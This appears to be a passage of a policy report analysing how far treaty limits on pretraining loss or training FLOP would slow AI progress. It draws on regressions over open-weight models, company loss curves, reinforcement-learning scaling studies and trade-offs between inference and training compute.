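Two models with equal loss may also have different bases. A company could train a new base on different data and reach the same loss on its own code, while the model improved in subjects that the test text doesn't cover. Some of the gain that Kaplan attributes to reinforcement learning could therefore have come from pretraining. Pretraining seems unlikely to explain most of the gap between GPT-4o and o3, though, since OpenAI's charts for o1 showed scores rising with more reinforcement learning and with more inference compute.

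### Ivanov's regression

Pairs of models with equal loss are rare, and someone arguing a case can pick the most striking ones. Ivanov, of the research group Aether, avoided such selection by using every open-weight reasoning model (one whose parameters anyone can download) for which he could find both an index score and the base model. He left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for his machine. The remaining 19 models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters.

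He measured each base model's loss on nine collections of text: three of web pages, three of code and three of miscellaneous material. All the text was newer than the models' training data, so no model could have memorised it. He also corrected for the different ways in which developers split text into tokens. He then fitted a formula of this kind:

index score = *a* − *b* × loss + *c* × release date in years.

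The three constants are the values that bring the formula closest to the real scores. *b* is the gain from a better base model, and *c* is the yearly gain from all other progress. If two models have the same loss but one came out a year later, the formula predicts that the newer one will score *c* points higher.

Ivanov found that *c* was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. He then used Epoch AI's method to calculate how fast the best open-weight reasoning models had improved in all, and got 13.3 points a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives

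6.9 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 52%,

with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. By this estimate, about half of the progress in open-weight models would have continued if their base models had stopped improving. Over three years, that would mean a gain of about 21 points instead of 40.

This is why Ivanov says that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress. The limit would stop the improvement that comes from lower loss but not the other 6.9 points a year. Companies could also move researchers and chips from pretraining to post-training, which might speed up the remaining improvement. But "at most" is too strong, because at the bottom of his interval the limit would cut progress to about a third of its normal speed. He also warns that the result may not transfer to the leading closed models.

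A gain of 6.9 points a year looks modest compared with OpenAI's jump from GPT-4o to o3, but OpenAI's comparison includes the switch from an ordinary chat model to a reasoning model, while all 19 of Ivanov's models could already reason. Because that switch has already happened, his figure is a better guide to how much improvement an agreement signed now would still allow.

#### How the open models may have learned from better ones

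The date term in Ivanov's formula covers everything that improved over time apart from loss. This includes better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and distillation from stronger models. A developer who fine-tuned an open model on the answers of a leading American or Chinese model would have raised the open model's score without changing the loss of its base model. The formula would count that gain as progress at a fixed loss, even though it depended on someone else having trained a better base model.

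Under a worldwide cap, those better teachers would not exist, so the date term would overstate how much progress could continue, perhaps by a lot. In DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2.5-32B, the version that learned from R1 scored more than 25 points higher on a mathematics contest than the version trained without a teacher.

The range of sizes makes this problem worse. Newer base models usually have lower loss, so the formula can separate the effect of time from the effect of loss only because some of the new models are small. A small model from 2026 may have the same loss as a much larger one from 2025. But small models are the most likely to have learned from a larger model in the same family, and the best model allowed under a cap would have no larger one to learn from.

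A cap that only some countries adopted would have a different effect. If only American companies obeyed it, American developers could still distil from Chinese models, and the open-weight figures would be more realistic. Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distil from but could still improve their own base models.

#### Other limits of the estimate

Ivanov compared an average over all 19 models (6.9 points) with a figure based only on the best model at each time (13.3 points). If the leading laboratories are also better than average at post-training, the fraction of their progress that doesn't depend on loss could be higher than 52%.

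Nineteen models is also a small sample, and they are not fully independent, because models from one company tend to share data and methods. When Ivanov repeated the analysis with different types of text, the result hardly changed. More drastic changes, such as using models from only one company, changed the result more, but 52% always stayed within the error margins.

His formula also assumes that a year of progress adds the same number of points to any base model. If reinforcement learning works better on stronger base models, a model held at a high loss would gain less than one held at a low loss. How much a cap slows progress could then depend heavily on where governments set it.

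### OpenAI's faster progress in pretraining

Kaplan's OpenAI examples come mostly from 2024 and early 2025, when the company's base models were hardly improving, so any progress had to come from other sources. OpenAI's newer figures show a very different situation.

Cotra and Denain, writing with Tom Cunningham for METR, plotted the losses of 13 OpenAI models against their release dates. They excluded an unreleased internal model from the fit and fitted two straight lines, which met in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor between four and ten, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article from the Swedish news site Techkoll.

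The factor is so uncertain partly because the earlier decline was uneven. OpenAI puts GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99 and GPT-4's at about 0.91. Two years after GPT-4, o3's loss was still 0.902. Most of the improvement before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a straight line fits those years poorly.

If loss really has begun to fall this fast, a limit on loss would now be much more restrictive than Kaplan's examples suggest. How much more depends on whether the faster decline lasts and how much it improves models' abilities.

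#### Whether the measurement is sound

Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of testing on code. Ivanov found some evidence against this. Among open models, losses on code and on ordinary web text moved closely together, and both gave about the same estimate of progress. But he could not test OpenAI's models or use its private sample. Mowshowitz, in Don't Worry About the Vase, doubts that the curve is an artefact but notes that OpenAI admits it has little test data.

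He also notes that OpenAI began splitting text into tokens differently with GPT-4o and may not have corrected its chart for this. The new method generally splits a passage into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token, so the chart could be missing some of the improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If so, models improved more before 2026 than the chart shows, and the later acceleration was smaller than it looks. The change cannot explain the sharp fall in 2026, which came long after it, and it would not affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3.

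Anthropic's curve is a useful check because it comes from a different company and different data. From Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had a loss of 0.250. From then until November, the loss of the company's best released models fell at a rate of about 0.022 a year, or 0.043 if the latest unreleased model is included. The decline was between 1.3 and 2.4 times as fast as before, well short of OpenAI's sevenfold change. METR also finds a less distinct acceleration at Anthropic, according to Techkoll, and suggests that this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

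That fits an explanation from the LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together at once. If so, OpenAI would have been catching up, using research and chips it had already accumulated. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss of its models fell by an average of about 0.04 a year. If gw is right, that average may be a better forecast than 0.156, although it would still be nearly twice the rate METR found for the years before 2026.

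#### Why the index did not accelerate too

Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a sudden rise in scores to match the sudden fall in loss. If lower loss means greater ability, scores should have risen suddenly too.

In Kaplan's numbers, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.028 from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, and the score rose by ten points. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.141, about five times as much. If the score had risen in proportion, it would have gained 50 points. It gained 27, even though OpenAI also had 19 more months to improve its post-training.

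In a December 2026 note, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested that models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, and that improving this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss stays about the same. OpenAI may have relied more on this skill at some times and more on pretraining at others, so overall progress could have been steady even though progress from each source was uneven. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and METR describes the note as less carefully reviewed than its usual reports.

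If it is correct, the progress that a pretraining cap would not restrict has slowed, even though the index has been steady. OpenAI's post-training gains would have been large while pretraining stalled and smaller once pretraining recovered. In that case, a cap might slow development by more than half, at least until companies moved their effort back to post-training.

Alternatively, the index may not capture what the better base models can do. Pachocki wrote that a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Common benchmarks use problems with known answers, so a model that starts solving open problems may gain only a few points. His example supports the idea that pretraining produces new kinds of ability, but it doesn't show that the lower loss was enough, since OpenAI also trained that generation of models to reason.

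### A one-time gain or a faster rate

If a cap lasts several years, it matters whether reasoning raised models' ability once or made them improve faster. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared, the best models improved by about 14 index points per year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason. A one-time gain would have raised scores without changing how fast they rose afterward.

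In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observes that when each company has its own trend line, the 2024 acceleration is really an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suggests that both changes could have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic about a year later. A common alternative explanation for the later change is that AI coding agents had begun to speed up Anthropic's research.

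Under either explanation, a cap that limits only pretraining would be less effective. If reinforcement learning doubled the rate at each company, the cap would miss a large source of progress. If coding agents are responsible, they can help with post-training research as well as pretraining. But Anthropic's loss was also falling during this period, so the company's faster rise in scores does not show how much its models would have improved if the pretrained model had stayed the same.

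These results don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of longer reasoning at inference. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason at greater length, as it did with R1-Zero, and the model can then use that longer reasoning on the benchmarks. A rule that counted training compute would cover only part of the combined gain. Separating the two effects would require limiting each model to the same number of output tokens and measuring how much of the improvement remained. The index scores also don't measure how much compute the gains required, and a 15-point rise could come from a fine-tuning run that used very little compute or a great deal.

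### From a limit on loss to a limit on FLOP

Ivanov's estimate applies to a limit on loss, but the treaties under discussion limit FLOP. The difference between the two grows as algorithms and data improve.

On the day of Kaplan's post, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that set new records for ability, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many had used much less. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one training run. He adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need so much of it.

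A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would thus have done little to stop Anthropic's loss from falling in 2026. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at the same figure, and Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for such thresholds to be lowered to 10²⁵. The disclosure does not show that a developer could have trained these models within the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft.

For a fixed FLOP cap, Ivanov's 52% is therefore closer to a minimum. By his figures, the remaining 6.4 points or so a year came from lower loss. If, for illustration, half of this came from more computation and half from better algorithms and data, a FLOP cap would stop only the first half, and progress would continue at about 10 points a year, or three quarters of its normal speed. Governments could prevent this by lowering the cap every year or by restricting research, as MIRI proposes.

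These rates also measure progress from the starting point the cap sets. If the cap were well below current practice, new base models would at first have a higher loss than existing ones, and developers might need years to catch up to where they were. The setback would be smaller if they could keep their existing models.

Raschka said he would like to see OpenAI's curve with training FLOP on the horizontal axis instead of time. That chart would show how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs, which a FLOP cap would have prevented, and how much came from better methods, which a cap would not have prevented.

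## Whether reinforcement learning stays cheap as it grows

R1's training added only about 5% to the chip time DeepSeek had used to train V3. If that ratio is typical, a cumulative cap would hardly restrain reinforcement learning. If it was low only because R1 came early, later developers will have to fit much larger reinforcement-learning runs under the same cap, and a state that cheats will need more chips to match them.

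### Spending since R1

Few developers publish how much computation they spend on reinforcement learning. Those that do have reported a growing share.

| Date | Model | What the developer disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | Post-training took 0.2% of all chip hours |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning took almost 4% as many chip hours as V3's pretraining |
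| April 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | About ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1 |
| July 2025 | xAI's Grok 4 | A chart with reinforcement learning about level with pretraining |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | A post-training budget above 10% of the pretraining cost |

The rows are not strictly comparable. OpenAI's ratio comes from a chart in o3's launch video, and the size of either run can't be worked out from it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. DeepSeek's 10%, from *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), covers all post-training and refers to cost rather than FLOP. The company trained separate specialist models for six fields, such as mathematics and programming, trained a single model on their answers, and then ran thousands more steps of reinforcement learning on that model. It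 also gave too little post-training compute as one of three reasons open models had fallen behind closed ones, so it presumably believed its American competitors were using more.

Some developers still use most of their computation for pretraining. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its post-training took about nine days, but pretraining used most of the chip hours. The institute ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings, because the theory of reinforcement learning is less developed than pretraining theory. A cap that counted only the final run would exclude the computation used in these trials.

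Outside estimates of the size of o3's reinforcement learning run differ widely. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) guesses that the run was about as large as GPT-4's pretraining and that companies had enough chips for one 30 times larger. Ord, writing in October, used an illustration in which reinforcement learning added 1% to the cost of pretraining for o1 and 10% for o3. The two o3 figures conflict less than they appear to, because Redwood's guess is in chip time and allows for the lower efficiency of reinforcement learning. If the chips ran at a tenth of their pretraining speed, a run could match pretraining in chip time but use only a tenth as many FLOP. R1-Zero's published settings imply a speed in that range. But both figures are guesses, and neither should carry much weight in a treaty negotiation.

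DeepSeek's 2026 reports describe growth in the number of runs and tasks. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained more than ten specialists with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then merged them through on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities a specialist would give each token. By September, the training described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) required millions of simultaneous sandboxes, which are isolated environments where a model can run programs and use tools. DeepSeek keeps the sandboxes outside its pool of AI chips, so a FLOP count for the chips would leave out much of the resources this training uses.

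In 2025, Redwood Research thought a shortage of useful tasks was limiting reinforcement learning more than a shortage of chips, and expected growth to continue more easily if AI could produce the tasks. DeepSeek now uses AI agents to produce tasks on a large scale. One agent picks a task from a public code repository or a past working session, another prepares the files and tests, several more attempt the task, and another checks for errors and ways to cheat. The company used no new training algorithm for V4.1-Flash and credits essentially all the post-training gains to more and better tasks.

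### What the scaling curves measure

Using more computation for reinforcement learning makes sense only if the model keeps improving. Researchers plot loss against computation for pretraining, but for reinforcement learning they usually plot a pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed on problems held back from training. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so the curve must flatten eventually.

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip hours studying its shape, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, they had the model answer 1,000 held-out problems 16 times each. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

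*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / [1 + (*C*ₘ / *C*)ᴮ].

*R*(*C*) is the pass rate after computation *C*, and *R*₀ is the starting pass rate. *A* is the ceiling that the curve approaches with unlimited computation. *C*ₘ is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain. *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%. At *C*ₘ it reaches 40%. Reaching 56%, which is nine tenths of the total gain, takes nine times *C*ₘ if *B* is 1 but only three times *C*ₘ if *B* is 2, and in both cases the last few points take a lot of compute.

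Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip hours of a 100,000-hour run, and the second half followed it closely. The run took about as many chip hours as training R1-Zero, but it used newer chips and trained a model with less than a quarter of the active parameters.

The ceiling, however, depends on the training recipe as well as the base model. Calculating the model's final outputs with more precise numbers raised *A* from 0.52 to 0.61 with the same base model and problems. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its progress at first but raised the ceiling. Many other popular techniques changed only how quickly the model approached the ceiling. A larger base model also had a much higher ceiling, and it overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with one sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A developer whose curve flattens may therefore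 have reached the limit of its recipe rather than of its base model, so inspectors shouldn't treat a plateau as permanent.

#### Later fits

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied pretraining and reinforcement learning together, which would be too expensive with large language models. They used chess instead. They pretrained models of up to a billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles. Most runs ended long before a plateau, so they fitted a straight line against the logarithm of computation:

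score = *f*(pretraining loss) + *g* × log₁₀(*C* / reference amount).

Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds *g* points to the score. A lower pretraining loss raises the first term, so the model scores higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. More pretraining tokens raise *g*, so each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds more points. A billion-parameter language model trained mainly on mathematical text followed the same pattern.

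This is good evidence for Pachocki's view that pretraining matters for everything built on it. It also suggests that reinforcement learning should not remain a small part of training compute. For the smallest model in the comparison, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. For larger models, the fitted formula put the best share between about 20% and 28%. These percentages may not carry over to models like V3, because the formula covered budgets of at most 10²¹ FLOP, thousands of times less than V3's pretraining. But DeepSeek's disclosures show the same upward trend.

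It remains hard to predict when the gains will run out. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and found that the S-curve and the straight line both fit the results almost perfectly. They then extended training to 350 steps, nearly doubling the computation. The version trained on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to flatten. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the first 200 steps. Predictions for programming and planning were also less reliable than those for mathematics.

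Large laboratories have reported continued gains from more reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues cite Meta's April 2026 account of its Muse Spark model, in which training scores rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of reinforcement learning steps. V4.1-Flash's scores on programming tasks also kept rising with more steps. But Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) that scaling laws need not exist for every environment. They found predictable trends for agents that play two video games, but in one game the best model size did not rise steadily with computation.

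### Ord's argument from OpenAI's charts

Ord has argued since October 2025 that reinforcement learning scales badly and that its early gains took little compute only because developers started from almost none. His evidence begins with the two charts OpenAI published with o1, which each cover roughly a hundredfold increase in compute on a logarithmic scale. Over that range, more inference compute raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%.

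The line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep as the line for inference, so the same improvement takes twice as many tenfold increases in computation. Ord calculates that raising a score from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would require 10,000 times the computation. This is roughly consistent with a chart from o3's launch, in which the score rose from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases. At this rate, increasing reinforcement learning tenfold improves the score about as much as tripling inference.

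To compare this with pretraining, Ord uses earlier estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute gives the same gain as a thousandfold increase in inference. Inference needs three tenfold steps for that gain and reinforcement learning needs six, so reinforcement learning compute would have to grow a millionfold. Each of OpenAI's GPT models used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before, so matching the gain from one model to the next through reinforcement learning alone would be far too expensive.

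Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning also adds proportionally more to the total training cost as reinforcement learning's share of that cost grows. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining cost, an increase of about 9%. If the two stages cost the same, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining cost, which is 5.5 times as much. Ord thought the leading companies were close to spending equally on the two stages in late 2025, and that perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase remained after GPT-5.

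The arithmetic is sound, but the slope comes from one company's results on one kind of test. The method and training tasks are also more or less fixed in the charts, and developers can change both. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling without a larger run, and DeepSeek credited V4.1-Flash's gains to its training tasks. Anthropic's models kept improving in 2026 between versions with nearly equal pretraining loss. Ord's argument is therefore more convincing as a warning about relying only on larger runs than as a forecast that progress from reinforcement learning will stop.

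### How much a pass or fail can teach

Ord's other argument, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), is about how much information a model gets from training. In pretraining, the model receives the correct answer after predicting each token. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes roughly 16 bits, but a trained model can guess much of the text, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining.

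In reinforcement learning on a task with a pass-or-fail score, the model writes an entire answer and learns only whether it succeeded. If it succeeds with probability *p*, the result provides on average

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits.

This is largest when *p* is one half, at 1 bit. It falls to about 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10%, and to 0.08 at 1%. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, 1 bit is 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. If an agent writes a million tokens before it learns whether it has finished a long software task, it gets three million times less per token than in pretraining. Developers increasingly want to train on such tasks, so the problem should get worse.

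R1-Zero's results suggest that this may matter little in practice. Grading its 5.3 million answers as right or wrong provided at most 5.3 million bits of information, less than a megabyte. Ord estimates that V3's pretraining provided about 4.4 × 10¹³ bits, over eight million times as much. Yet reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a hard mathematics contest from 15.6% to 77.9%. A reader of Ord's work raised a similar objection about o3, which clearly improved on GPT-4o by much more than reinforcement learning's share of the information would suggest.

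Ord anticipates part of this reply, noting that his numbers are upper limits on what a model can learn and that some bits are more useful than others. Whether a proof works is always relevant to proving things, while the exact wording of a careless forum comment is nearly useless. Developers can also give credit for partial success. Ord tentatively suggests that reinforcement learning gives a model depth in the subjects it trains on, without the breadth that pretraining gives. He expects fewer surprising abilities in subjects nobody chose to train.

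This would somewhat reassure treaty members worried about unpredictable general abilities. But a state that wants one dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer networks, doesn't need broad abilities and can choose training tasks that teach that skill.

Another reader found a gap between Ord's two arguments. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computation as pretraining, its curve on a logarithmic chart would lie further to the right but be just as steep. The slope would be flatter only if the information per unit of computation fell during training. Ord agreed that his explanation didn't quite fit the shape of the data.

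Longer answers could account for the missing part. R1-Zero's answers lengthened roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If the computation per step grows in the same way, total computation grows as the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the computation allows only ten times as many steps. That would halve the slope on a logarithmic chart. A developer could avoid some of this loss by limiting the length of answers.

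The same reader also thought the slope would improve as companies spent more on training tasks, since a model trained on too few problems overfits to them. He guessed that matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in pretraining might take a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning, which is still a large increase but smaller than Ord's millionfold. In the same discussion, someone else argued that companies might use most of their compute for reinforcement learning anyway, because it can teach skills missing from ordinary text.

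### Whether reinforcement learning creates new ability

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, its gains should end once the model is reliable, and a cap on pretraining would then limit the model's abilities. If reinforcement learning can create new abilities, that limit might keep rising for as long as a developer can pay for more training.

Researchers test this by giving the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem. A measure called pass@*N* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *N* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

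1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

A model that solves a given problem once in a thousand attempts will almost always fail on the first, but it has a 64% chance of at least one success in 1,024. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more useful while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves one 10% of the time and the other 1% of the time. Its single-attempt score is 5.5%, but with 1,024 attempts it almost certainly solves both. If reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 90% and cuts the second to zero, the single-attempt score rises to 45%, while the score with 1,024 attempts falls to 50%.

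In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given few attempts, but the base models matched or overtook them when given many. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens reasoning the base model already has.

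Liu, Diao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion the same year in *ProRL*, a study of prolonged reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps, using 16,000 chip hours. They regularly reset the reference copy that limits how far the model may change, and used other measures to keep its answers varied. The model found solution strategies that its base model had not shown, and it improved most where the base model had rarely succeeded. This suggests short training runs may have made reinforcement learning look more limited than it is.

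Both effects appeared in the 2026 experiments. When Cheng and colleagues gave models up to 1,024 attempts, the trained model most often scored higher on the first attempt but lower over all 1,024, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a planning task where the base model rarely succeeded, training on mathematics raised the single-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and the score with 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Adding programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on one programming benchmark. The result therefore depends on the base model, the training data and the test.

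They also compared how the models solved problems. The base model used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question over 16 answers, while the trained model used 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies may not be new, because a base model that uses a strategy 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not using it in 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues prove that a model can solve more problems within a given number of attempts just by using its existing strategies in different proportions.

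Chess allows a more direct test, because researchers can calculate the probability a model gives to every legal move. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves the model already ranked highly. On harder puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. It also strengthened wrong moves, which helps explain why scores with 16 attempts improved much less than scores with one.

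None of these experiments shows a model learning something for which its base had no starting point. Pass-or-fail scoring makes that difficult, because the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail. However, a model can learn to solve easier problems first and then use what it learned on harder ones. Over a long run, many small steps of this kind could take it well beyond its base, even if each one only strengthened something it already did occasionally.

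Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or makes existing ones reliable may matter less to governments than to researchers. A base model that writes a working attack program once in 10,000 attempts is of little use to someone who can't easily tell which one works. Raising the success rate to one in two creates a practical danger. A pretraining cap would limit such gains only where the base model's success rate was too low for reinforcement learning to improve. Existing base models may contain many abilities that nobody has yet made reliable.

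### When a post-training limit would bind

MIRI's draft limit of 10²³ FLOP per post-training run is tighter for larger base models. The table estimates training compute for three DeepSeek models using the usual rule, 6 × active parameters × tokens. V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens. V4.1-Flash trained on 45 trillion tokens, and the table assumes that each token passed through the 16 billion parameters the model uses to generate text. The last column assumes that chips run at a fifth of their pretraining speed during reinforcement learning, the upper end of the estimate for R1-Zero.

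| Base model | Pretraining FLOP | Limit as a share of pretraining FLOP | Limit as a share of pretraining chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3% | 15% |
| V4.1-Flash | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.3% | 12% |
| V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 1% | 5% |

DeepSeek's post-training budget for V3.2, which has as many active parameters as V3, was more than 10% of the pretraining cost. If DeepSeek had spent exactly 10% on a single run at full pretraining speed, that run would have used about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, over three times the limit. At a fifth of that speed, it would have used about 7 × 10²² FLOP, which is under the limit. The limit therefore starts to restrict post-training at roughly the level of spending DeepSeek had reached by the end of 2025. For a base model as large as V4-Pro, it would do so at about half that share of the pretraining cost, or less if the chips ran faster.

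MIRI's draft counts each run separately, and DeepSeek already divides its post-training into many runs. If it had divided V3.2's post-training compute equally among six specialists and the final model, each run would have used less than 5 × 10²² FLOP, even with the chips running at full speed. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek also merges the parameters of models from several reinforcement learning runs and starts new runs from the result, specifically to use more computation than a single run can. A limit on individual runs would hardly restrict this method unless inspectors refused permission for the later runs.

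The draft is stricter about other changes to existing models. To prepare V3.2 for a more efficient attention mechanism, DeepSeek trained it on another 944 billion tokens of text, which took about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP before reinforcement learning began. The draft treats all further training of an existing model as post-training, so it would have forbidden this step if DeepSeek had done it in a single run.

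A cumulative count would also matter under the European Union's rules. By the rule of thumb, V4-Pro's pretraining used 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the 10²⁵ threshold. Adding 4% for post-training would put the total over the threshold, and the Commission's guidelines would generally count the specialists' training too. The estimate leaves out attention, which might put pretraining alone over the threshold.

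Whether such limits also restrain ability depends on the slope of the curve. If every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds the same number of points, a developer whose spending is cut tenfold loses only that number of points. By Ord's conversion, a user could make up for the loss by running the model with about three times as much inference compute. The poor scaling that makes reinforcement learning expensive to expand therefore also weakens the effect of a FLOP limit, at least for users who have spare chips and tasks on which longer reasoning helps.

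## How far inference compute can replace training compute

A training cap does not restrict running a finished model for longer, or many times on the same problem, because none of that computation counts as training. How much training this extra computation can replace depends mainly on whether anyone can recognise a right answer when the model produces one.

### Ways to spend more on an answer

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to have the model write more reasoning steps before it answers, so that later steps can build on earlier ones and correct them. This works only if the model notices its mistakes, as R1-Zero learned to do during reinforcement learning. The model can also take in only a limited length of text at once, so software that lets it work for millions of tokens has it replace older parts of its record with summaries.

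Many separate attempts raise the chance that at least one is right, but the user still has to pick that one out. Voting does this by choosing the most common answer. Suppose 40% of a model's attempts at a problem give the right answer and 30% give one particular wrong answer. With enough attempts, voting will almost certainly pick the right answer, but if the percentages are swapped, it will almost certainly pick the wrong one. As attempts increase, the score from voting therefore levels off at the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right.

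A checker, such as a program that runs code against tests or verifies each step of a formal proof, can find right answers that are rare. But even a small error rate can make the answers it accepts unreliable. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, and the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts it accepts 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about half the time. Another 100,000 attempts would not improve those odds. If the model solves a harder problem once in 1,000 attempts, the same checker accepts about ten wrong answers for each right one. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) similarly finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that extra inference beats extra training when the judge is good and the task is easy enough, and that this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

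Search applies the check before the answer is complete. It keeps several partial solutions, estimates how promising each one is, and uses most of its computation on the best. This is very effective in board games, where a neural network can learn to estimate who is winning. Partial proofs and half-written programs are harder to judge, and DeepSeek gave up on this kind of search while developing R1.

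In a team of agents, one copy of a model divides the task, other copies work on the parts, and the first combines the results. The task has to divide into parts that can be done separately, and someone has to check them. If a project has 20 parts and each is right 95% of the time, the whole is right only 36% of the time. If checking raised each part to 99.5%, the whole would be right 90% of the time.

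### The exchange rates before reasoning models

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, made an early measurement of this trade-off using Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 versions of a program based on DeepMind's AlphaZero, then varied their inference compute by having them search from 1 to 512 positions per move. On a nine-by-nine board, ten times the training compute allowed about fifteen times less inference compute with no loss of strength, so ten times the inference compute could replace about seven times the training compute. Each version's strength followed an S-curve as its search grew, so the gains from more search eventually ran out.

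Jones was surprised that inference, which takes so little compute, could replace training so easily. Jones suggested that this is because a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in every position that might arise.

Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson looked at more methods in Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023). The last column of the table applies their estimates to a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

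| Kind of task | Extra inference | Training it replaces | Training that a 10²⁴ FLOP model could match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Tasks with many reasoning steps or separable parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many attempts | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP |

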